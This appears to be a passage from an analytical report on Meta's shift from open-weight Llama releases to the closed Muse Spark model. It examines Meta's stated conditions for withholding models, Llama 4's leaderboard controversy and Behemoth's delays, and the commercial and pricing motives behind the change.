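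Size and competition form a single argument because releasing a model so big that only a few rich companies can run it mostly benefits those companies, many of which compete with Meta. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't appear in the memo, which gives only safety as a reason for caution.

### The conditions side by side

| Date and statement | Condition for withholding a model | Type of reason | Could outsiders check it? |
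|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2024, interview with Patel | The model's abilities change in kind, and Meta can't mitigate the harms | Safety | No. Zuckerberg named no ability or test |
| 18 April 2024, same interview | Release no longer helps Meta | Cost and competition | Hardly. The savings would show up mostly in Meta's own accounts |
| 18 April 2024, same interview | The model itself becomes the product | Competition | Partly. Outsiders can see how Meta uses and sells a model |
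| 23 July 2024, letter | None | None | Nothing to check |
| 14 July 2025, spokesperson, in BusinessGhana | None. Meta expects "a mix" of open and closed models | None | Only that both kinds exist |
| 30 July 2025, memo by Meta | Superintelligence raises new safety concerns | Safety | No. Zuckerberg named no concern or threshold |
| 30 July 2025, earnings call by Meta | The model is too large for many others to run | Usefulness to others | Yes, if Meta publishes the size |
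| 30 July 2025, same call | Release would mainly help competitors | Competition | Partly. Outsiders can see who could run the model, but not how Meta weighs this |
| 30 July 2025, same call | The model approaches "real superintelligence" | Safety | No. Meta decides how close is too close |

Size is the only reason in the table that an outsider could easily test. The others depend on how Meta judges its own interests or a danger it had not described in these statements. This doesn't make them dishonest, but Meta could cite almost any of them for almost any model, and nobody could show that it had applied them inconsistently.

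### Which conditions were new

Zuckerberg was most consistent about safety. He told Patel in 2024 that safety concerns could stop a release, and wrote the same in 2025. But his trigger for withholding a model shifted from a qualitative change in any model's abilities to the approach of superintelligence, which he defined on the earnings call as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". If he meant that literally, he had raised the bar, since a model could be very dangerous without being better than people at everything.

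By July 2025, Zuckerberg was treating size as a possible reason not to release a model, which was new. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B despite its size, and in the spring of 2025 Zuckerberg still thought distillation would make Behemoth useful.

A small number of well-equipped developers could have distilled Behemoth for everyone else, and Zuckerberg knew how big it was when he told Patel that its value lay in distillation. This weakens a reply Meta could make, that fewer people could have run Behemoth because it was about five times the size of the 405B and, unlike the 405B, would not have fitted on one server.

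Zuckerberg's remarks about competitors are harder to reconcile with what he had written before. In 2024 he argued that releasing a model gave away little because other companies had models nearly as good. By the spring of 2025 this was even more true of open models. He told Patel that Llama had been the only really innovative one a year earlier, and that there were now "a bunch of them". The reasoning in his letter implies that Meta had less to lose from releasing a model in 2025. He may have come to think that rivals could learn more from Meta's models than he had assumed. If so, he changed his mind, although he told Anmuth that he had not particularly done so.

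Meta had another way to deal with very large competitors, the user limit in Llama's licence. Zuckerberg said in both interviews that the limit was there to make firms such as Microsoft and Amazon negotiate before they resold his models. But it did not restrict smaller laboratories, some of which were now serious rivals.

### Whether the presumption flipped

Most critics thought Meta had stopped assuming that it would release its best work. Few claimed it had once promised to release everything. Engadget compared the July 2025 answer with the 2024 letter and found it "notably different", while acknowledging that Meta would keep releasing some models. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025) was more cautious, writing that Meta might play down its earlier strategy. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2025) called the change a "critical pivot" and thought the sentence about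 care mattered for Meta's business as well as for safety.

Siegler rejected this view most strongly, in *A Personal Read of 'Personal Superintelligence'*. He predicted that Meta would say nothing had changed because it would always open-source some of its work, and replied, "Come on." He saw the memo as a "huge mentality shift" that ended the release of Meta's most advanced models. He also found it odd that Meta had discovered safety only in 2025, since most of the industry had raised safety objections to the Llama strategy when it began. The 2024 interview shows that Meta was already considering safety before then, but Siegler was right that Zuckerberg had been dismissing the objection for years.

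Some of the coverage helped Meta's case by overstating how much its policy had changed. Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta's AI superintelligence breakthrough* went further than Zuckerberg had when it reported that Meta would "no longer release its most advanced AI models to the public". TechCrunch's *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* suggested that he had written the 2024 letter before Meta began to feel it was falling behind. But it also mentioned that executives had become obsessed with beating OpenAI's GPT-4 while developing Llama 3, which was before he published the letter. They were already worried about OpenAI when he argued for openness, so that worry can't by itself explain why he later became more guarded.

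Meta correctly replied that it had never released everything. But the models it had withheld, such as Voicebox, were not flagship language models, so they show only that Meta was willing to make exceptions for other kinds of models.

The reply would be stronger if Meta had been keeping better language models for itself all along. TechCrunch's article of 14 July, as BusinessGhana printed it, claims that the company used "more advanced closed-source models internally", including for the Meta AI assistant. But it gives no evidence, and statements by Meta's executives suggest otherwise. Zuckerberg said in April 2024 that the assistant would run on the same Llama 3 that Meta was giving to developers, and Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors on the July 2025 call that Llama still powered it. Meta may have tuned its private copies for the assistant, but that is a much smaller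 difference than keeping a separate, stronger model.

Both sides can be right because they mean different things by "policy". If the policy was that Meta reserved the right to withhold a model, it did not change. If the policy was to release the flagship unless Meta had a particular reason not to, whether it changed depends on whether Meta had such a reason when it withheld one.

The statements are too vague to show whether Meta's policy changed. "Careful about what we choose to open source" sounds as though Meta now needs a reason to release a model, but Zuckerberg had also said in 2024 that Meta would look at each release separately. The spokesperson's "mix" is even less informative, because it would fit whether Meta opened its flagship and closed a voice generator or closed the flagship and opened a small model.

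### Muse Spark and the old conditions

Muse Spark, the flagship Meta launched without downloadable weights in April 2026, is a better test of this view. Meta described it as a small model with known weaknesses, so it was neither too large for others to use nor close to superintelligence in Zuckerberg's sense. Meta may have judged an open release riskier than the limited one it chose, but it did not say so at launch.

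The condition Zuckerberg named in 2024 that best fits Muse Spark is that the model might become the product. His memo presented a personal superintelligence as what Meta meant to offer people, and he said on the earnings call that better models made people use Meta AI more. If the model was now what attracted users, releasing it openly would have been more like publishing Instagram's code than publishing a server design. This is probably the strongest case that Meta applied an old condition to new facts. But the same Llama models had run the assistant while anyone could download them. Neither Zuckerberg nor the spokesperson said in July 2025 that the model had become the product, so the claim that nothing had changed depends on a reason Meta did not give.

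Meta has since released weights again, with an August 2026 essay by Zuckerberg (covered in Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*), so its prediction of a mix of open and closed models came true. But not everyone close to the company saw the mix as the old policy. In April 2026, Axios reported that some of Meta's largest new models would stay closed and, citing its sources, called this "a shift toward a more hybrid strategy".

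## The view that Llama 4's failure forced a new start

Meta never said why it withheld the weights of Muse Spark, and one possible reason would have been embarrassing to admit. On this view, Meta stopped releasing its flagship models because for about a year it had none worth releasing. Llama 4 disappointed people, its largest model never became good enough to release, and Zuckerberg gave the work to a new team with no attachment to Llama or to releasing it openly.

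There is good evidence that poor performance kept Meta from releasing Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and led the company to start again. There is much less evidence that Meta's policy of open release ended with the old models, and unless it did, Llama 4's failure can't explain why Muse Spark wasn't openly released.

### The launch of Llama 4

Meta launched Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April 2025. Anyone could download two of the models, Scout and Maverick, the same day. Meta only previewed the third, Behemoth, because it was still training. All three were mixtures of experts, the design Meta had avoided the year before, so each has far more total parameters than active ones. The Llama 4 figures below come from Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025).

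| Model | Experts | Active parameters | Total parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | None (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | Released |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16 | 17 billion | 109 billion | Released |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 128 | 17 billion | 400 billion | Released |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 16 | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | Previewed only |

Maverick has about as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but uses only about one in 24 of them for each token, which makes it far cheaper to run. A compressed version of Scout fits on a single H100 chip.

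Meta got a good deal of value out of Behemoth before it had to decide whether to publish it, because the model served as the teacher for the smaller models. During pre-training, Maverick learned from both the word that actually came next and the probabilities Behemoth gave to all the possible next words. The balance between the two shifted as training went on. Computing those probabilities with a model of Behemoth's size takes a lot of processing, and Meta wrote that it amortized this work by distilling during pre-training, with separate runs of Behemoth only for data it added later. Meta credited the quality of both released models to this teaching.

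In the announcement, Meta gave no hint of a change in policy. It repeated that openness was good for developers, for Meta and for the world, and gave unfinished training as its only reason for holding Behemoth back. Meta claimed that Behemoth already beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. But *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* pointed out that it trailed three reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These were OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which was already available for anyone to download.

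Meta also planned a reasoning model, Llama 4 Reasoning, and Zuckerberg said there would be news of it "in the next month", according to Engadget's *Meta introduces Llama 4 with two new AI models available now*. The model apparently never came out, since *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark, which came a year later, as Meta's first new AI model since Llama 4.

### How good Scout and Maverick were

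Maverick was a better model than the 405B. It scored 67% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, compared with 51% for the 405B, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. Epoch AI's combined score for Maverick is 132, four points higher than the 405B's. But the 405B had ranked third among the models Epoch AI was tracking when it came out, and Maverick ranked 15th of 101. Other developers had improved faster in the nine months between the two releases.

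Maverick was a good model for many purposes. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, at first gave Maverick 49 points on its index, one behind GPT-4o and four behind the latest version of DeepSeek's V3, another model with downloadable weights. The firm later raised the score to 50 after changing how it marked multiple-choice answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports these figures and notes that Maverick cost as little as a tenth as much to use as GPT-4o.

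Llama 4 did much worse on long documents, even though Meta had advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens at once. In Fiction.live's tests, which consist of questions about events and characters in long stories, Scout answered 15.6% of questions correctly at 120,000 tokens and Maverick 28.1%, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The argument that Llama 4 failed is based on how the models compared with rivals and how far they fell short of Meta's claims. The dispute over Llama 4's ranking on a public leaderboard made that shortfall very visible.

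### The leaderboard dispute

On LMArena's leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, members of the public send a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMArena converts the votes into a score for each model, and a 100-point lead means that voters should prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time. Meta announced a score of 1417 for Maverick, which put it in second place, above GPT-4o and just below Gemini 2.5 Pro. That was an unusually high rank for a model anyone could download.

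However, nobody could download the model that had earned the high ranking. Meta had submitted a variant called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which its own materials described as "optimized for conversationality". The announcement called it an "experimental chat version", so Meta had disclosed the difference, though few people would notice the wording. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) credits TechCrunch with the first report. Simon Willison, an independent researcher who had been impressed by the ranking, told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

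Two days after the launch, LMArena responded that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. LMArena also promised to release more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, add the public version of Maverick to the leaderboard and tighten its policies (full statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta had not explicitly broken the existing rules, according to The Verge.

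The comparisons showed that the experimental model wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. With LMArena's adjustment for length and formatting switched on, the model fell from second place, the rank Meta had advertised, to fifth. The version people could download ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder cautioned that very small margins separated many of the models, and that the same list put the older Qwen 2.5 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which few programmers would have agreed with.

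Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and looked forward to seeing what developers did with the released version. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a more serious rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions used to test it. He thought the uneven quality people were seeing came from services that had not yet set the models up properly.

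At the end of April, Dwarkesh Patel asked Zuckerberg about Maverick, which was then 35th on the leaderboard. Zuckerberg replied that many such tests were easy to game. He said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that came near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). His criticism of the leaderboard is reasonable, but it is less persuasive because Meta had put the tuned version's score in its own announcement.

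Meta had tried out many more variants than the public knew about. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested as many as 27 private models on Chatbot Arena in a single month before the launch. LMArena let a few developers test models this way and publish only the scores they liked. This raises the published score even if the developer does nothing to please voters, because every score contains some luck. If 27 variants are equally good and chance typically shifts each one's score by 10 points, the developer will choose the luckiest, whose score will be about 20 points too high. When the variants differ, the developer also learns which style voters prefer.

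Most of the researchers who wrote the paper worked at Cohere, a competitor of Meta's, and they say they began the study after noticing how seldom the site showed their own model to voters. They found that Google, OpenAI and Amazon had also benefited from private testing. LMArena had allowed the practice, and Meta was the extreme case.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times. He said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. If that is true, the practice was not limited to LMArena. But LeCun had also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first LLaMA, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. In the published quotations, he doesn't say that anyone trained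 Llama 4 on test questions, the charge Al-Dahle had denied.

LeCun, quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, said Zuckerberg was "really upset" and "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this". He said Zuckerberg then sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, which had built Llama. This is the most direct testimony that Llama 4 led to the reorganisation. LeCun was senior enough to have seen Zuckerberg's reaction, although he was leaving on bad terms. Outside analysts Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) also write, in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, that the "disastrous" release spurred Zuckerberg to rebuild his entire AI organisation.

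### Behemoth's delays

In the interview at the end of April, Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel that Behemoth was coming up and would be Meta's first model "at the frontier". About two weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was delaying it. Meta had originally meant to release Behemoth in April, at its first AI conference for developers, then moved the date to June, and now expected to release it in the autumn or later. The article, Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025), relies on unnamed people, who said that engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly and that some staff doubted it was enough of an advance on earlier models to justify a public release. Meta declined to comment. All these dates were internal, and Nusca (2025) points out in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta had never publicly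 committed to one.

Engineers and researchers also worried that Behemoth would not live up to Meta's public claims about it. The row over Maverick had just shown that once a model's weights were available, anyone with enough hardware could rerun the tests and compare the results with Meta's. A closed model gives its developer more control over such comparisons, so the failure could have made Meta warier of open release in particular. However, nobody quoted in the article draws that conclusion, and none of its sources mentions a plan to make Behemoth closed. They were discussing whether it was good enough to release at all.

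Delays were also fairly common at the time. The Journal noted that OpenAI had pushed back GPT-5 and that Anthropic had not yet released Claude 3.5 Opus, which it had announced the previous year. Meta might still have released a limited version of Behemoth. A more telling sign is the report that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for the lack of progress and were considering major changes to its management. A month later Meta hired Alexandr Wang, and in July the new division's leaders were discussing dropping the model.

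### What may have gone wrong in training

Meta has not published an account of why Behemoth fell short. The most detailed outside theory comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) blame two design choices, as well as the training data and poor management. (This is Dylan Patel, a different person from the podcaster.) They present these causes as what they believe happened and mostly don't say how they know.

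The first design choice concerns attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. Ordinary attention covers all the earlier tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A text of 10,000 tokens involves about 50 million pairs of tokens. According to SemiAnalysis, Meta reduced the computation in Behemoth by cutting the text into chunks and having most layers of the model use only the earlier tokens in the same chunk. With chunks of 1,000 tokens, the same text needs only about 5 million pairs, but in those layers the first token of each chunk can't draw on anything before it. A few layers still covered the whole text, but SemiAnalysis thinks they were not enough to make up for this.

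This would hurt a reasoning model most, because its reasoning can run to thousands of tokens and a later step often depends on an earlier one in a different chunk. SemiAnalysis believes Meta lacked the tests that would have exposed the problem in time. The poor results on Fiction.live's long stories fit this theory but support it only weakly, because they come from Scout and Maverick, which SemiAnalysis says avoided some of Behemoth's flaws through distillation.

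The other design choice was how Behemoth assigned tokens to its experts. Usually, the router picks the best expert or few experts for each token. Some experts may then receive many tokens while others receive few and get little training. Meta reportedly started with the reverse method, in which the router picks the best tokens for each expert. If a training step covers 128,000 tokens and there are 16 experts, each expert might get the 8,000 tokens that suit it best. This keeps all the experts equally busy and makes good use of the chips, but one token may go to several experts and another to none.

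The method also works badly when the model is in use. In training, each expert has thousands of tokens to choose from, but the model writes its answers one token at a time, which leaves the experts hardly any choice. SemiAnalysis says that Meta switched to the usual method partway through training and ended up with a worse model than if it had used that method from the start. Meta's description of Maverick, in which each token goes to one of 128 experts and to an expert that all tokens share, seems to match the usual method, but it doesn't show that Behemoth switched midway.

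SemiAnalysis also says that Meta switched during the run from public collections of web pages to pages gathered by its own software, and had trouble cleaning them and removing duplicates. The article's estimate that Behemoth needed "3-4x order of magnitude" more text than Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens can't be right as printed, because taken literally it means thousands of times more. Meta reported over 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4, slightly more than double. Finally, SemiAnalysis says the team had competing research directions with nobody to choose between them, and habitually added design changes without testing each one separately.

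If even half of this is true, it would explain why Zuckerberg wanted new people and why they wanted to start over, but not why Meta changed its release policy. None of the supposed defects has anything to do with releasing weights. A new team could have replaced the attention design, cleaned the data and then released the new model's weights.

### The people who left

The failure could still have changed the policy indirectly, by leading people who would have defended it to leave. The obvious example is LeCun, a prominent advocate of open models. On 11 November 2025 the Financial Times reported that he had told colleagues he planned to leave within months and start his own company (Smith, 2025). He announced his departure that month, five months before Meta launched Muse Spark.

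But LeCun didn't say he left over openness. He told the Financial Times that large language models were "a dead end" on the way to superintelligence, and that Meta's new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled". He also resented reporting to Wang, whom he called young and inexperienced. "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," he said. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is working on systems that learn from video and spatial data. LeCun was also still at Meta in July 2025, when Wang's group reportedly first discussed a closed model.

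It is also not obvious that the policy depended on particular researchers. By May 2025, 11 of the 14 researchers credited on the original LLaMA paper had left Meta, and the Journal notes that a different team had built all the later Llama models. Meta had therefore changed teams once before, and it became more open afterwards, beginning with Llama 2.

Meta also seems to have kept using openness to attract recruits. SemiAnalysis reported on 11 July 2025 that Meta's pitch to them included "a shot at building the best open-source model family". Three days later, the New York Times described the talks about a closed model. The pitch makes it harder to believe that Zuckerberg had assembled the new team to end open releases, although a recruiting pitch commits a company to very little.

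The people Zuckerberg listened to did change. Wang and his colleagues had no reason to defend a model they hadn't built, and the people who had built it were out of favour. If LeCun is right that Zuckerberg lost confidence in the old team, a member of that team who argued for releasing the next flagship would have had little influence. I think this is the most plausible way Llama 4's failure could have affected the policy, but it explains only why nobody successfully objected, not why the new leaders wanted a closed model.

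### Whether failure explains a closed Muse Spark

Meta kept Muse Spark closed even though the model was a recovery by most measures, which suggests that lacking a good enough model was not its only reason for withholding weights. Meta said Muse Spark matched Maverick's abilities using less than a tenth of the training compute. *Life After Llama* reports that it scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index at launch, fourth overall, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at 57 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 53. It was weaker at programming, where it scored 47 to GPT-5.4's 57.

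Someone who favours the failure explanation could reply that Muse Spark was not good enough either. Kan and colleagues compare it with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese models with downloadable weights, released around the same time, that beat it on most benchmarks. They suggest it could be called a step backwards for Meta, since Llama 3.1 405B had been among the best open models when it appeared. Had Meta released Muse Spark's weights, developers might have tried it, found the Chinese models better and written about another disappointing Meta release.

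That may have worried people at Meta, but it had not stopped the company before. Meta released Maverick even though it trailed DeepSeek's V3 on the Artificial Analysis index. Keeping Muse Spark closed also didn't hide its weaknesses, because Meta published its scores, admitted the gap in programming and let anyone try the model in a free app.

Falling behind gives a company reasons both to open its models and to close them. SemiAnalysis thinks the real shock for Zuckerberg was losing the lead in open models to DeepSeek. Once Llama was no longer the best model people could download, fewer of them would build on it, and Meta would get less outside help in return for releasing its weights. On the other hand, a company in fourth place gives away fewer secrets than the leader does, and may need the goodwill more. Zuckerberg had made much the same argument in his 2024 letter. Which reasons mattered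 more depended on what Meta now wanted from its models, and we can't infer that from Llama 4's poor reception.

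## The view that it was a commercial and competitive decision

In July 2026, three months after it launched Muse Spark, Meta began charging businesses to use the model. According to Quartz (2026), it had never charged businesses for one of its AI models before. A company that sells access to a model has an obvious reason to keep the weights private, because customers who can download the model can run it themselves or buy the same service from another company. Perhaps Meta gave its models away while that cost it little, and stopped once they had become very expensive to build and it wanted to sell access to them.

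Much of this view fits what happened, but Meta charges very little for Muse Spark and still earns almost all its revenue from advertising, so the sales it was protecting can't have been worth much yet.

### Why free models suited an advertising company

Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in revenue, or 98%, in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026). As Zuckerberg pointed out in his 2024 letter, giving away Llama models cost Meta no revenue. OpenAI, however, lost a possible sale whenever a business downloaded Llama instead.

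Releasing models openly also benefited Meta. People who run a model on their own machines pay for the computing, so some of them write software that makes it run faster, and Meta can use that software too. In 2024 Zuckerberg gave a 10% saving as an example of what such work could achieve.

Free models could also hurt Meta's rivals. Suppose OpenAI charges $10 for a job that a free model does almost as well for $2 of computing. OpenAI has to cut its price, persuade customers that its model is worth five times as much, or lose them. Any revenue it loses is money it can't spend on a chatbot that competes with Instagram for people's time. Free models could have this effect whether or not anyone at Meta planned it.

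### The rising cost of building models

Meta's capital spending, which goes largely on data centres and their equipment, was $39.2 billion in 2024. It rose to $72.2 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026), and in October 2026 Meta (2026) told investors to expect $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026. It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter alone, nearly as much as in all of 2024. Its operations generated $32.8 billion in cash that quarter, which no longer covered its capital spending. Its board approved a new class of non-voting shares, partly so the company could raise money.

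Meta's staff costs were also rising. In October 2025 the company said that pay, "particularly AI talent", would be the second-largest cause of its cost growth in 2026, according to The Independent's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025). Kan and colleagues write that some offers to researchers exceeded $1 billion, and that Meta spent more than $1 billion buying out the venture fund of two recruits, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. In May 2026 Meta also announced a group of about 3,000 engineers who would write practice tasks for its models full time. In each task, a model attempts a whole job, such as fixing a bug, and is rewarded in training if it succeeds. Kan and colleagues write that leading developers will pay $5,000 or more for one decent coding task.

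Spending more on a model doesn't necessarily make it more costly to give away, though. By the time Meta decides whether to publish the weights, it has already paid for the training, and keeping them private won't recover that money unless Meta sells the model or uses it to do something rivals can't. The capital figures also overstate what Muse costs because, as Kan and colleagues note, a meaningful share of the new computers will run advertising and post recommendations.

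Investors wanted to see a return on Meta's spending. Mint's *Meta still has a lot to prove in AI race* put the company's capital spending for 2025 at 37% of its projected revenue, the highest share among the very largest technology companies. Microsoft and Google were also spending heavily, but other businesses were already renting their computers to run AI. Nat Schindler, an analyst at Scotiabank, wrote that Meta would "need to see a bevy of new revenue streams" to justify its outlay. Charging for its models was a fairly obvious way to add one.

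The same spending strengthens one of Meta's old reasons for openness, which was that outsiders' improvements could save it money. A 10% saving on Meta's capital spending would have been worth $3.9 billion in 2024, and would be worth $14 billion if it spent $140 billion. Outsiders can't improve everything Meta buys, but if Zuckerberg still expected them to make Meta's computers more productive, he had more to gain from their help than before.

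### Whether rivals copied Llama

CNBC's unnamed sources said in December 2025 that people at Meta were frustrated with Chinese laboratories for using Llama's design, and another outlet mentioned DeepSeek by name. DeepSeek's own publications confirm that it built on Llama. In January 2024 it wrote that the detailed design of its 67-billion-parameter language model largely followed LLaMA's. A year later it released its reasoning model R1 along with several smaller models, two of which it had made by training Llama models on R1's answers.

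Neither fact shows that DeepSeek got its best models from Meta. R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts whose design DeepSeek had mostly worked out itself, at a time when Meta's flagship was still a dense model. The two smaller models are Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. So it is fair to say that DeepSeek borrowed from Llama early on, but misleading to suggest that this is how it overtook Meta. Meta also gained from this kind of borrowing, since it trained Muse Spark partly on the outputs of other companies' open models.

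Withholding weights would not have fully protected Meta from imitators, because competitors can also copy a design from a research paper, and Meta had published detailed papers on Llama. To prevent that, it would also have to stop explaining how it builds its models, and it has largely done so. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, a newsletter article on Muse Spark 1.1, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. This secrecy fits a concern about imitators better than a concern about public misuse, since knowing a model's parameter count would do little to help someone commit fraud.

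The Next Web drew a similar conclusion when Muse Spark came out. Meta presented the closure as temporary, but The Next Web's "more candid reading" was that a company trying to catch up does better if it keeps its technical advances to itself. This is a journalist's inference, though it is consistent with what CNBC's sources said and with Zuckerberg's remark on the July 2025 earnings call that some releases might mainly help competitors.

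### Meta starts selling access

Meta launched its paid service, Meta Model API, with Muse Spark 1.1, at first only for developers in the United States. Meta charges $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, including those the model generates while reasoning before it answers. According to the company's developer guide, *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026), anyone already using OpenAI's software can switch by changing three settings, which makes Meta's model as easy to leave as it is to try.

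*Meta Sparks A Price War* gives rivals' prices per million output tokens as $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Claude Fable 5. Meta was therefore charging between a twelfth and a sixth as much. That comparison overstates Meta's price advantage, because the rival models are stronger overall and a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses a lot of them. Muse Spark 1.1 was cheap for its quality, but not the cheapest. In Artificial Analysis' tests it cost $0.26 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got the same overall score for $0.21.

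Kan and colleagues noticed that Meta had priced its model just below GLM 5.2, which had the same score and came from the Chinese open-weight developer Z.ai. They thought the pricing "feels intentional". If they are right, other companies' models were already limiting what Meta could charge, even though Meta had not released its own model's weights.

Meta has since expanded the business. Muse Spark 1.3, released in September, is available outside the United States and through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Meta has also moved Muse Code out of beta with new plans. The tool runs several copies of Muse Spark on a programming job from the user's terminal. On 10 November, LLM Reference's *Meta Model API Models* (2026) listed seven models on Meta's API.

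Meta closed Muse Spark in April without offering it for general sale. This seems odd if the aim was to sell access, but a company with that aim might well have waited until it had a model people would buy. Meta admitted at the time that Muse Spark was weak at coding, which is much of what developers pay for, and version 1.1 was better at it. The July launch makes it plausible that Meta already planned to sell access in April, but doesn't prove it.

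### What an outside host could charge

Companies such as Fireworks AI and Together AI run open-weight models and sell access to them. If Meta had published the weights of Muse Spark 1.1 and let anyone sell access, these companies would have competed with it. How much this would have hurt Meta depends on what the model costs to run. Meta has not disclosed that, so the costs in this example are invented.

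A customer sends the model 4 million tokens for a large programming job and gets 1 million back. Meta charges $1.25 per million tokens sent and $4.25 per million returned, for a total of $9.25. An outside host rents an eight-chip server for $24 an hour and completes eight such jobs an hour, so each job costs the host $3. It adds 25% for other expenses and profit, and charges $3.75.

A second host with the same costs can't charge much more than that, because customers can switch by changing a few settings. Neither can Meta, unless customers value something else it offers. If Meta's costs are also $3 a job and it cuts its price to $3.75, it keeps $0.75 a job, down 88% from $6.25. On these assumptions, Meta has a strong reason to withhold the weights.

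If each job instead costs $8 to run, the host has to charge $10, which is more than Meta charges, so Meta loses few sales by publishing the weights. With the same mark-up, hosts can undercut Meta only if their costs are below $7.40 a job. The closer Meta's price is to its costs, the less it gains by keeping the weights to itself. Martin Peers of The Information suspected that Meta was selling at a loss, writing that it apparently intended to spend a fortune on subsidies. If so, every customer who leaves for an outside host saves Meta money.

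Hosts of open models do compete on price. AI Stats lists eight hosts selling the same open model at prices from $0.30 to $1.25 per million output tokens. Sacra's *Baseten's lower-cost token model APIs* argues that prices drop sharply once a model is no longer proprietary, and that the pressure lasts because customers can switch hosts with little new code. Its evidence is weaker than its reasoning, because it compares Llama with a different, more expensive OpenAI model.

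Meta provided a better test on 15 October 2026, when it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Outside hosts could then sell access to the model, and they charged the same price as Meta charges for its closed model. The table compares what two of these hosts, Doubleword and Fireworks AI, charge for Muse Spark Open and for a DeepSeek model.

| Model | Seller | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
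|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (closed) | Meta | $1.25 | $4.25 |
| Muse Spark Open | Doubleword | $1.25 | $4.25 |
| Muse Spark Open | Fireworks AI | $1.25 | $4.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Doubleword | $0.12 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Fireworks AI | $0.30 | $1.20 |

DeepSeek's model costs two and a half times as much at one host as at the other, while Meta's costs the same at both. Price Per Token shows Together AI also charging $1.25 for input. Doubleword discounts the DeepSeek model by about a third for customers who can wait for their results, but offers no discount on Muse Spark Open. Fireworks still charged the same price four weeks after the release, according to ModelCompare (2026).

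Several companies with different costs probably didn't set the same two prices by chance. The most likely explanation is the licence. A firm with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta to sell access, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Such an agreement could include a fee or a minimum price. This is an inference from the matching prices, which the hosts' price lists don't explain.

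If the licence does keep prices up, Meta can publish weights without letting hosts undercut it. Meta could have tried this with Muse Spark in April, since it had already put a condition on very large companies in the Llama 2 licence three years earlier. Fear of outside hosts is therefore a poor explanation for keeping Muse Spark closed. A licence gives Meta much less protection against a big customer that runs the model for its own staff, or a competitor that downloads it to see how it works.

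### What Zuckerberg said, and what others inferred

In a July 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Zuckerberg connected the paid service with the closed weights. Siegler's *Your AI Margin is Meta's Opportunity* quotes him as saying that because the model wasn't open source, this was probably the "first time that we're doing a real serious API". He was explaining why Meta needed a paid interface, not why it closed the model. Outsiders who can't download a model need another way to build on it, whatever the reason for closing it.

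He didn't present the service as a way to make money, either. He said other laboratories' prices had "very high margins" and that Meta could offer similar intelligence for much less. On X, he wrote that Meta was concentrating on strong models "at very low cost" (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*).

In the Bloomberg interview he also said Meta builds its own models because a company has to shape the underlying technology to make the best products. He doubted that advanced AI would become a commodity, since Anthropic was keeping its strongest model largely to itself. Siegler adds that Meta has spent years dependent on Apple's phones and wouldn't want to repeat that. These are good reasons for Meta to own a model, but they don't explain why it would withhold that model from others. In 2024 Zuckerberg would probably have treated a rival's decision to withhold its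 best model as an argument for open weights.

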